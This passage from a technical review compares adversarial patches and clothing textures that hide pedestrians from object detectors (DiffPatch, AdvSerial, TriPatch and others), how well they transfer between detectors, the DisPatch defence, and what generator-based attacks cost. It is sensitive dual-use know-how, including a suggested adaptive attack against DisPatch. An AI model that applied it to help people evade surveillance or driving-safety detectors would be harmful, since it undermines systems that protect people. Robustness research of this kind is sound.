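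DiffPatch beat the GAN patch more clearly in a test on four sets of photographs, lowering average precision by 2.8 to 8.2 points more. That test measures transfer to new images, not to new detectors.

The near tie is further evidence that a larger latent space doesn't by itself make a stronger patch. Stable Diffusion's latent code for a 512×512 image has 16,384 numbers, compared with 120 for BigGAN, yet DiffPatch gained only 0.2 points on the surrogate. However, the cap on δ limits DiffPatch to a small part of that space.

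T-SEA, an unrestricted patch designed to transfer, did best on the other YOLO detectors. Its lead came almost entirely from YOLOv4, YOLOv10s and YOLOv12s. It did worse than DiffPatch on Faster R-CNN, DETR and RT-DETR (a faster variant of DETR).

### How much of the chosen picture survives

DiffPatch is effective partly because it runs the whole procedure twice, using the finished patch from the first run as the starting image for the second. On YOLOv4-tiny, its success rate was 75.5% after the first run, 3.4 points below the GAN patch, and 79.1% after the second.

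The second run also made the patches less recognisable. Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o describe each reference picture, then used CLIP to score how well the patch matched the description. The score fell from 77.6% to 69.4% for the YOLOv4-tiny patch and from 73.2% to 60.0% for the YOLOv5s patch.

CLIP similarity is a limited measure of naturalness. It shows whether a patch still depicts a cat, but a badly distorted cat may score quite well. The main comparison also gives no CLIP scores for the GAN patch or the earlier diffusion patch, so it doesn't show that DiffPatch looks more natural than either.

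The other ablations concern ways to preserve the picture. Starting from the halfway code kept more of the picture's meaning than running all 50 steps, because small changes to the code had fewer steps to grow. Without the mask, the details were visibly distorted. Wang and colleagues tried caps on δ from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.5 as a compromise between attack strength and CLIP similarity.

They also printed nine designs on T-shirts and, with 20 participants, collected 1,131 photographs in places such as shopping malls and underground stations. They report that the shirts often evaded YOLOv5s, but they tested no other detector, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer in the physical world.

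### Moving outside the YOLO family

Wang and colleagues made a DiffPatch patch for each of eleven detectors and tried it on all the others. The averages below, calculated from their results, show how success depends on the surrogate model:

| Surrogate model | YOLO detectors | Faster R-CNN | DETR | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO (average of eight patches) | 39.3% on the other seven | 29.0% | 37.9% | 44.6% |
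| Faster R-CNN | 40.5% | 38.5% (white-box) | 43.7% | 45.5% |
| DETR | 53.1% | 37.0% | 46.5% (white-box) | 52.0% |
| RT-DETR | 34.4% | 27.1% | 37.9% | 56.3% (white-box) |
| None (ordinary picture) | 26.3% | 23.3% | 33.6% | 27.3% |

The patches made on YOLO detectors beat an ordinary picture by 13 points on other YOLO detectors, but by only 6 on Faster R-CNN and 4 on DETR. The patch made on DETR transferred far better, beating the picture by 27 points on the YOLO detectors.

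Measurements from July 2026 show a similar pattern with a different kind of attack. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed a clothing texture to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted high above the street. They adjusted the pixels directly, without a generative model, using photographs and computer-rendered people in motion, and added a loss that rewards long unbroken runs of missed detections.

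A texture trained on YOLOv5 succeeded 87.05% of the time on YOLOv2, but textures trained on YOLO detectors succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time on Faster R-CNN. In a separate test, clothing with a white, grey or random pattern caused about 6% of detections on Faster R-CNN to fail, so the weakest transfer result is no better than ordinary clothing.

Huang and colleagues also list a 79.24% success rate on Faster R-CNN for a texture supposedly trained on YOLOv2. That contradicts the range above. The figure may be for a texture trained on Faster R-CNN.

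Textures transferred better from Deformable DETR to the YOLO detectors than in the other direction. The texture trained on Deformable DETR succeeded 74.10% to 74.67% of the time on the YOLO detectors, while textures trained on those detectors succeeded 16.19% to 61.90% of the time on Deformable DETR. DiffPatch's results with DETR are consistent with this. But in Li and colleagues' tests of LGP's faint perturbations, attacks built on transformers transferred worst.

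Patches made on a detector that is hard to fool do not always transfer well. In *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) tested 280 patches, also made without a generative model, on 28 detectors. YOLO-NAS was among the most resistant, yet patches made on it transferred poorly. This result is a counterexample to the idea that a resistant detector might force the search to find more general patterns, which would explain why patches made on DETR transfer well. Patches made on RT-DETR also transferred poorly, as they did in the DiffPatch tests, so whether a detector contains a transformer is a poor guide to its value as a surrogate.

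### Why success on several YOLO versions is weak evidence

Early YOLO detectors have related backbones and predict boxes in similar ways, so results on four of them are closer to one repeated test than to four independent ones. Patch losses often target the objectness and class scores that these detectors use. A patch that lowers those scores may still leave enough of the person visible for Faster R-CNN's second stage to detect them. Huang and colleagues likewise attribute the weak transfer to differences in how detectors produce boxes and in their training objectives.

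YOLO detectors also differ considerably from one another. YOLOv7 gives each box a separate objectness score, but several later versions don't. YOLOv10 works without non-maximum suppression, and YOLOv12 has attention layers in its backbone.

Huang and colleagues' texture trained on YOLOv2 hid people from that detector 89.71% of the time. The small versions of YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 found 63.81% and 67.05% of the people, and YOLOv12 found 92.38%. Hu and colleagues' GAN patch had a success rate of 69.14% on YOLOv2, but the three newer detectors each found about 97% or more of its wearers. An attack can therefore work on old YOLO versions and fail on new ones, even without a switch to another detector family such as Faster R-CNN.

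Bayer and colleagues found that patches trained on larger surrogates generally transferred better than patches trained on smaller ones of the same design. All but one of the architectures they tested have YOLO in their names, so this doesn't show that a larger YOLO surrogate would improve transfer to Faster R-CNN.

### TriPatch and AdvAD

Two attacks from April 2026 aim to transfer more widely. Neither uses a generative model, so they serve here only as a comparison.

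Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) present TriPatch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. Its loss lowers confidence scores, moves boxes away from the real person and penalises overlap among the most confident boxes. Yan and colleagues say the overlap term makes boxes delete one another during non-maximum suppression. But minimising it pushes boxes apart, which would let more of them survive. The term may still help the attack because it also lowers the boxes' confidence.

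On INRIA, with the clean mAP defined as 100%, patches made on seven YOLO detectors reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to between 32% and 44%, and the patch made on Faster R-CNN itself reduced it to 28%. (The published table's labels conflict with the text on which detector is the target. These figures follow the text, because under the labels the YOLOv2 patch would be more effective against every other detector than the patch made on that detector.) This is much better transfer than AdvSerial achieved, but there is no plain-patch control. Hu and colleagues' grey square left Faster R-CNN with 61.5%, so covering part of the body may account for much of the damage.

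Yan and colleagues also report that TriPatch beat the GAN patch on all eight detectors. On Faster R-CNN, it lowered mAP to 28.40%, compared with 42.47% for the GAN patch. Each TriPatch score comes from a patch trained on the detector it was tested against, despite the stated black-box setting. The GAN patch's scores on five of the detectors match those that Hu and colleagues published, so the two patches may differ in size. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that TriPatch could look more natural and suggest disguising it as a common pattern.

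*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, which trains one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, so SSD is the only unseen detector in the main test. On COCO, SSD's mAP was 32.08% with the AdvAD patch, 37.47% with an unrestricted patch trained on YOLOv5 alone, 45.71% with the GAN patch and 52.07% with a plain white patch.

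The benefit depends on which detectors the attacker combines. A version trained on YOLOv5 and SSD left Faster R-CNN at 33.87%, no better than the 33.57% from the unrestricted YOLOv5 patch. Adding a second one-stage surrogate evidently did little to improve transfer to a two-stage detector.

AdvAD also adjusts the weight of each surrogate during training, but this made almost no difference. Without it, SSD's mAP was 32.18%, 0.1 points higher. Removing AdvAD's classification loss strengthened the attack on SSD, lowering its mAP to 30.29%, but weakened it on Faster R-CNN. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that every component improves transfer.

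### Hidden from people and hidden from software

A patch can look strange to people without triggering patch-detection software, or look ordinary and still trigger it. People judge whether a print looks odd on a shirt, while the software relies on whatever features separated patches from ordinary images in its training data.

Huang and colleagues ran NAPGuard, the patch detector that Wu introduced in 2024, on 525 real photographs per attack. It flagged the unrestricted T-SEA patch in 378 photographs and Thys and colleagues' patch, which people easily notice, in only 133. It flagged the GAN patch in 5 and the AdvSerial texture in 1.

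The low figure for AdvSerial doesn't measure how the texture looks to passers-by, and Huang and colleagues didn't ask people whether they noticed the clothing. The texture covers about 85% of the body and wasn't designed to resemble an ordinary picture. Huang and colleagues attribute its success against NAPGuard to how they joined the pattern's repeated tiles, choosing seams that avoid sharp changes in the detector's features.

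DiffPatch, by contrast, preserves a picture that people may accept as a normal shirt print, but Wang and colleagues don't test it against patch-detection software in their main experiments. They offer their T-shirt photographs for developing such defences.

### DisPatch: rebuilding the image to remove the patch

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model for defence. It processes every image before the image reaches the detector, without prior information about the attack.

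It divides the image into a 32×32 grid, coloured like a chessboard. An inpainting model, a diffusion model that fills in missing areas from their surroundings, regenerates the white squares while the black ones stay unchanged. A second pass regenerates the black squares. The regenerated squares from both passes are combined into a new image whose content resembles the model's training data.

Regeneration can also damage real objects, so DisPatch gives the detector an image that uses regenerated values only for the pixels that changed a lot. To find them, it measures how far each pixel has moved from its original colour, smooths the differences and sorts the pixels into a group with large changes and a group with small ones. If a pixel on a patch changes by 0.6 and one on a nearby wall by 0.05, DisPatch will probably replace the first and keep the second.

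Ma and colleagues trained an unrestricted patch and a GAN patch directly against each of three detectors. The mAP scores on INRIA, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, were:

| Target model | Clean, no defence | Unrestricted patch | Unrestricted patch with DisPatch | GAN patch | GAN patch with DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.0% | 49.8% | 90.3% | 70.7% | 84.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.3% | 51.0% | 93.2% | 71.3% | 90.6% |
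| DETR | 94.5% | 65.6% | 93.2% | 87.7% | 92.5% |

DisPatch recovered 93% to 98% of the mAP lost to the unrestricted patch, but only 66% to 77% of the mAP lost to the GAN patch. The GAN patch was the stronger attack on defended detectors, although it was weaker on undefended ones. It looks like an animal picture and so already resembles the inpainting model's training photographs, which may be why regeneration changes it too little for DisPatch to replace it. Each pass also leaves half the patch in place as a guide for filling in the rest.

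On clean images, DisPatch slightly raised mAP on all three detectors, perhaps because the inpainting model and the detectors had all trained on COCO, but average recall fell by 0.8 to 1.7 points. In 99% of indoor frames, a printed unrestricted patch kept YOLOv3 from detecting its wearer with at least 90% confidence. DisPatch reduced that share to 20%. Ma and colleagues did not repeat the physical test with a natural-looking patch.

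DisPatch was also tested against attackers who knew about it and trained the patch with an extra loss term. This term penalised any difference between the patch and its regenerated version, so that DisPatch would leave the patch unchanged. DisPatch flagged fewer pixels, but the patches lost much of their strength. With the lowest weight on the extra term, the GAN patch left an undefended YOLOv3 with 76.5% mAP, compared with 70.7% for the original patch. With DisPatch running, mAP was 84.5%, slightly above the original patch's 84.0%. The two training goals conflicted in almost every round.

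This is encouraging, but it covers only one way to adapt. An attacker could instead run each training image through DisPatch and then the detector, and adjust the patch to lower the detector's confidence. This would directly optimize the patch to work after regeneration, whether or not DisPatch flags it.

DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image, or about three images a second, on an A100 data-centre graphics processor. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend it for recorded surveillance footage rather than for driving. PAD, the closest competitor in accuracy, takes more than a minute per image.

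Ma and colleagues did not test diffusion-generated patches. A DiffPatch patch might be especially difficult for DisPatch, because its content comes from the same kind of model that the defence uses to determine what looks normal. But the adaptive attacks suggest that a patch which hardly changes under regeneration also tends to be weak. Running DisPatch on Wang and colleagues' T-shirt photographs would help show which effect is larger.

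## What a trained generator costs and when it pays

Wei and colleagues trained a generator largely because it needed 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 9.3 for DAG. Those times exclude the earlier work of finding a surrogate model with usable gradients, collecting training images and training the generator, perhaps more than once.

### The break-even number of images

An optimisation attack that takes t_opt seconds per image needs N × t_opt seconds for N images. A generator needs T seconds of training and then N × t_gen seconds. The two totals are equal when

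N = T / (t_opt − t_gen).

Below that number of images the optimisation attack is cheaper, and above it the generator is.

Wei and colleagues report neither their training time nor their hardware, so the table uses an assumed T of 10 hours, except in one row where training is five times faster. That speedup is the middle of the range that Liang and colleagues claim for the MI attack. The last two rows use times that Chow and colleagues measured, minus the 0.14 seconds that detection takes.

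| Optimisation attack | Time per image | Generator's time per image | Assumed training time | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG, original UEA tests | 9.3 s | 0.01 s | 10 hours | about 3,900 images |
| DAG, original UEA tests | 9.3 s | 0.01 s | 2 hours | about 775 images |
| DAG, slower published timing | 60 s | 0.05 s | 10 hours | about 600 images |
| DAG, independent test | 7.85 s | 0.03 s | 10 hours | about 4,600 images |
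| TOG, independent test | 1.54 s | 0.03 s | 10 hours | about 23,800 images |

Attacking the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 would take 12.8 hours with DAG, at 9.3 seconds per image, and about two hours with TOG. A generator would take 10 hours to train and 50 seconds to run, making it somewhat faster than DAG but much slower than TOG. It breaks even with DAG at 3,900 images and with TOG at 23,800. In video at 25 to 30 frames per second, 3,900 images is little more than two minutes of footage, and 23,800 is about a quarter of an hour.

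The generator's speed has little effect on the break-even point. In *AIM*, Li, Ma and Jiang (2025), a different team from those behind TransRPN and LGP, timed attacks on image classifiers. PGD took 543.5 milliseconds per image, an existing generator called CDA took 3.0, and CDA with AIM's extra module took 7.8. Assuming 10 hours of training, the module would raise the break-even point from about 66,600 images to 67,200, even though it makes the generator 2.6 times slower.

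The formula also leaves out differences in how useful the altered images are. In Chow and colleagues' tests, UEA was weaker than TOG on the surrogate but usually stronger on other detectors, where DAG barely worked. An attacker who needs transfer would gain almost nothing from the version of DAG they tested, no matter how many images were altered.

### Is ten hours realistic?

There is a way to estimate the break-even point without knowing the hardware. UEA's best generator came after six passes through 5,011 images, so training processed about 30,000 images. Each time, the program ran Faster R-CNN on the image and sent a gradient back through it, which is also most of the work in one round of DAG. If the two cost about the same, the cost cancels out and

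N ≈ (images processed in training) / (rounds per attacked image).

Xie and colleagues measured an average of 41 rounds for DAG on this type of detector, which gives 30,000/41, or about 730 images. TOG runs 10 rounds, which gives about 3,000 images. OSFD runs 200 rounds, which gives only 150 images, though each round should take less compute because OSFD attacks the backbone alone.

In Chow and colleagues' tests, a round of DAG took at most 0.26 seconds. At that speed, UEA's 30,000 training steps would take a little over two hours rather than ten.

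This figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the work of running and updating the generator and discriminator. It also counts only the six passes that led to the best generator, and Wei and colleagues presumably trained for longer to find out that the sixth was the best. They also had to choose a weight for each term of the loss, and any failed attempts add to the total.

*Focused Adversarial Attacks* reports a time of 8.4 seconds for the older training method, which suggests that training could take much longer. If that means seconds per image in each pass, six passes would take 70 hours and the break-even point against DAG would be about 27,000 images. Ten hours is a reasonable middle value, but the true training time could be several times higher or lower.

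Liang and colleagues say generators are hard to extend to large datasets, and an estimate of training time supports this. The COCO training set that Chow and colleagues describe has 117,264 images, 23 times as many as UEA used. If six passes through VOC take 10 hours, six through COCO would take almost ten days, or about two days if training were five times faster. But a larger, more varied set may need fewer passes. Li and colleagues made only one pass through ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images. That is still more than 40 times the number UEA processed in six passes, although a classifier takes less compute to run as a surrogate than Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues don't report training hours or hardware either.

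### Why the published times for DAG disagree

Nguyen and colleagues list DAG as taking at least a minute per image, rather than 9.3 seconds. They take that figure from *Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection*, a 2020 conference paper by Xu, Zhu and Wang. The same comparison lists UEA as taking no more than 0.05 seconds.

The number of rounds explains part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues, citing the same paper, put DAG at 50 to 100 queries per image, compared with Xie and colleagues' 41 rounds. The average depends on the images and on how many reach the round limit without the attack succeeding.

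Each round must also have been slower. Even at the fastest rate the figures allow, 100 rounds in one minute, a round took 0.6 seconds, more than twice the longest it could have taken in Chow and colleagues' tests. RAP shows a similar gap, taking 3.9 seconds in those tests and at least a minute in the comparison by Xu, Zhu and Wang. A slower processor, larger images or less efficient code would explain this. For DAG, the number of region proposals matters too, because keeping 3,000 instead of 300 gives the detector's second stage ten times as many boxes to classify.

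Nguyen and colleagues don't say what hardware produced the slower times, and their summary of the comparison lists the software framework as "Not specified" and the code as unavailable. Chow and colleagues ran all four attacks on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 2080 SUPER graphics card. Their figure of about 8 seconds for DAG is close to the original 9.3 and is the best documented of the three.

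The disagreement also affects the break-even figure of 600 images, which combines a slow time for DAG with an unchanged 10 hours of training. A slow machine would slow down training as well. If it accounted for the whole gap between 9.3 and 60 seconds, training would take about 65 hours and the break-even point would return to 3,900 images. The break-even point falls only to the extent that the gap comes from the extra rounds.

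The slower set of times also seems to exclude preparation. In it, the printed patch by Thys and colleagues is in the same class as UEA, at no more than 0.05 seconds per image. Making a patch takes a long optimisation, so that can only be the time to apply a finished one.

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) consider it nearly impossible to compare attacks thoroughly from the existing literature, because papers use different datasets, efficiency metrics and measures of perturbation cost. The timings of DAG are a small example.

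### When each frame has a deadline

For live video, an attack has to finish each frame before the next one arrives. Nguyen and colleagues cite a requirement of at least 10 frames per second for detecting fast objects such as traffic, and 2 to 3 frames per second for people walking through an area.

UEA can process 20 to 33 frames per second at 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per image, which is fast enough for either task. At the 0.3 seconds listed for the original video test, it processes only about three frames per second, which is too slow for traffic.

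DAG and RAP are too slow for both tasks. TOG is a closer competitor to a trained generator than DAG, the usual comparison. It takes 1.54 seconds per image on Faster R-CNN and 0.37 seconds on SSD300. The SSD300 time is equivalent to 2.7 frames per second, which is within the range for watching pedestrians.

Another alternative is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every image. Chow and colleagues describe a version of TOG that works this way. Like a generator, it requires training, but afterwards the attacker only has to add two arrays of numbers. Nguyen and colleagues write that perturbations computed for a specific image are generally more effective, so a generator is worth the extra computation only if it does more damage than one fixed pattern. None of the timing comparisons above includes that test.

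### Paying again for a new surrogate or aim

An attacker can change the goal of an optimisation attack with almost no extra computing time. Depending on the loss, TOG can cause random errors, make objects vanish, create false ones or assign chosen labels. On Faster R-CNN, each of these attacks took between 1.60 and 1.68 seconds per image, including detection.

A single-target generator has its target class fixed in its weights, so each new class needs another generator. Li and colleagues trained generators for three target classes, a great grey owl, a goose and a French bulldog, and averaged the results. At 10 hours per generator, covering COCO's 80 classes would take 800 hours, and covering ImageNet's thousand would take more than a year. Each generator would also have its own break-even point, so an attacker who wanted only a few hundred images per class would do better with optimisation.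 Fang and colleagues avoid training one generator per class by using a single generator that handles many labels.

Changing the surrogate also means retraining. UEA's class loss and attention map both depend on the detector's region proposals, so switching to SSD or DETR would require a new loss as well as a new training run. GAMA and LPD-Attack are easier to set up because they need only a classifier, plus CLIP for GAMA, and these models are publicly available.

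A generator can become outdated too. Yahn and colleagues note that UEA and similar attacks built on Faster R-CNN perform poorly against detection transformers. An attacker who trained a generator in 2018 and now faces DETR may have to train a new one, and the images already attacked don't count towards the new break-even point. GAMA's results on DETR show that the new generator doesn't need a transformer as its surrogate.

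### Overfitting as a cost

Li and colleagues warn that a generator trained on one dataset or surrogate produces perturbations that "may overfit to that particular context". If they do, the attacker needs more varied training data, several surrogates, or another training run whenever the target changes.

Their own results suggest that optimisation attacks also overfit to the surrogate. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, an earlier generator called TTP made the surrogate report the chosen class 97.6% of the time but succeeded only 5.8% of the time on three transformer classifiers. AIM raised the transformer figure to 21.0%. PGD computes a new perturbation for each image but still scored 93.6% on the surrogate and 0.1% on the transformers.

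In untargeted attacks with a VGG16 surrogate, PGD did slightly better than AIM against the transformers, without any training. PGD reduced their accuracy from 80.1% on clean images to 69.6%, and AIM reduced it to 70.2%, although Li and colleagues write that AIM outperforms other methods on both convolutional and transformer models.

Only attacks with a training set can overfit to it, but generators did better in this test than that risk suggests. Li and colleagues trained generators on ImageNet and tested them on classifiers for types of bird, car and aircraft, using datasets the generators had never seen. Average accuracy fell from 82.8% to about 52.5% with either of two earlier generators and to 40.3% with AIM. PGD only lowered it to 72.6%, although it worked directly on the test images. What a generator learns from a large and varied dataset can evidently carry over to other images.

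Training on a small dataset like UEA's may be riskier, since TAP did much more damage to COCO detectors after training on COCO than after training on VOC. UEA's video results could have provided direct evidence, because ImageNet VID differs from VOC, but Wei and colleagues don't say whether they reused their VOC generator or trained another one on the video data. The results show good generalisation only if they reused it; otherwise, they had to train once for each dataset.

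### Pretrained models: no training, but a search for every patch

Hu and colleagues' GAN patch and DiffPatch replace training with a search for each patch. A finished patch needs no further computation, so the average computation per image falls towards zero as the attacker reuses it, even without a perturbation generator. A patch generator would be worth training only for an attacker who needed many different patches, for example a new one for each of hundreds of shirts.

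Some searches are also much longer. Kotuliak and colleagues' logo searches ran for up to 2,000 rounds each and succeeded only 5% of the time on SSD, so one usable logo took about 20 attempts on average. The 19 failed attempts alone used 38,000 rounds.

Each round takes more compute with a diffusion model than with a GAN. BigGAN generates a patch in one pass through its network. DiffPatch uses 25 denoising steps with two noise predictions in each, so it needs about 50 passes through a larger network.

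BBNP doesn't need gradients, but it uses up to 110,000 queries per patch. At the detection speeds Chow and colleagues measured, 110,000 queries would take about half an hour on the fastest detector and more than four hours on Faster R-CNN, not counting the time BigGAN takes to generate the patches. DAG uses 50 to 100 queries per image, so it would reach the same total after 1,100 to 2,200 images, and it needs gradients each time.

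Attacks that don't use a pretrained generator can also need long searches. Yahn and colleagues mention GARSDC, which attacks the target directly and can take more than 3,000 iterations. The original version of DPatch used up to 200,000, which Nguyen and colleagues call impractical. They add that an attacker who queries the target risks discovery. This is a disadvantage for BBNP, whereas a generator trained on a surrogate sends nothing to the target until the attack.

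### The generative attacks compared

The transfer column gives the hardest test on an unseen target in which the attack had a measurable effect. For patches, some of that effect comes from covering part of the person.

| Attack | What it learns or searches for | Kind of stealth | Use of object regions | Hardest transfer test passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UEA | Network that alters the whole image | Meant to be invisible, but with no fixed limit | Region proposals weight the feature loss | Faster R-CNN to YOLOv3 with other backbones: 38% to 56% of mAP lost | Detector with gradients; 5,011 images, six passes; 0.01–0.05 s per image, or 0.3 s in the video test |
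| MI attack | Modified UEA generator | Limits feature damage and cancels noise | Not described in the abstract | Detectors without proposals; no scores in the abstract | Training 4 to 6 times faster; no hours given |
| GAMA | Network that alters the whole image | At most 10 levels per pixel value | None; uses text naming two objects | Classifier and VOC images to four COCO detectors: average mAP from 59.4% to 12.1% | Classifier with gradients, and CLIP; one pass per image |
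| LPD-Attack | Network that alters the whole image | At most 10 levels per pixel value | Compares parts of the scene, without locating objects | Classifiers for other datasets and tasks; no detector test | Classifier with gradients; one pass per image |
| Logo search | Latent code of a pretrained GAN | Looks like a logo | None; the logo is a separate object | Faster R-CNN to SSD: 17% to 28% of logos | Detector with gradients; up to 2,000 rounds per attempt |
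| GAN patch | Latent code of a pretrained GAN | Looks like an animal picture | Patch placed on people | Faster R-CNN to five YOLO detectors: 37% mAP left, against 69% with a grey square | Detector with gradients; one search per patch |
| BBNP | Latent code of a pretrained GAN | Looks like an animal picture | Patch placed on people | Four other detectors to DETR: average precision from 95.4% to 77.9% | No gradients; up to 110,000 queries per patch |
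| DiffPatch | Change to a diffusion model's latent code | Keeps a chosen picture recognisable | Patch placed on people | DETR to eight YOLO detectors: 53.1% success, against 26.3% for an ordinary picture | Detector with gradients; two searches per patch, 25 denoising steps per round |
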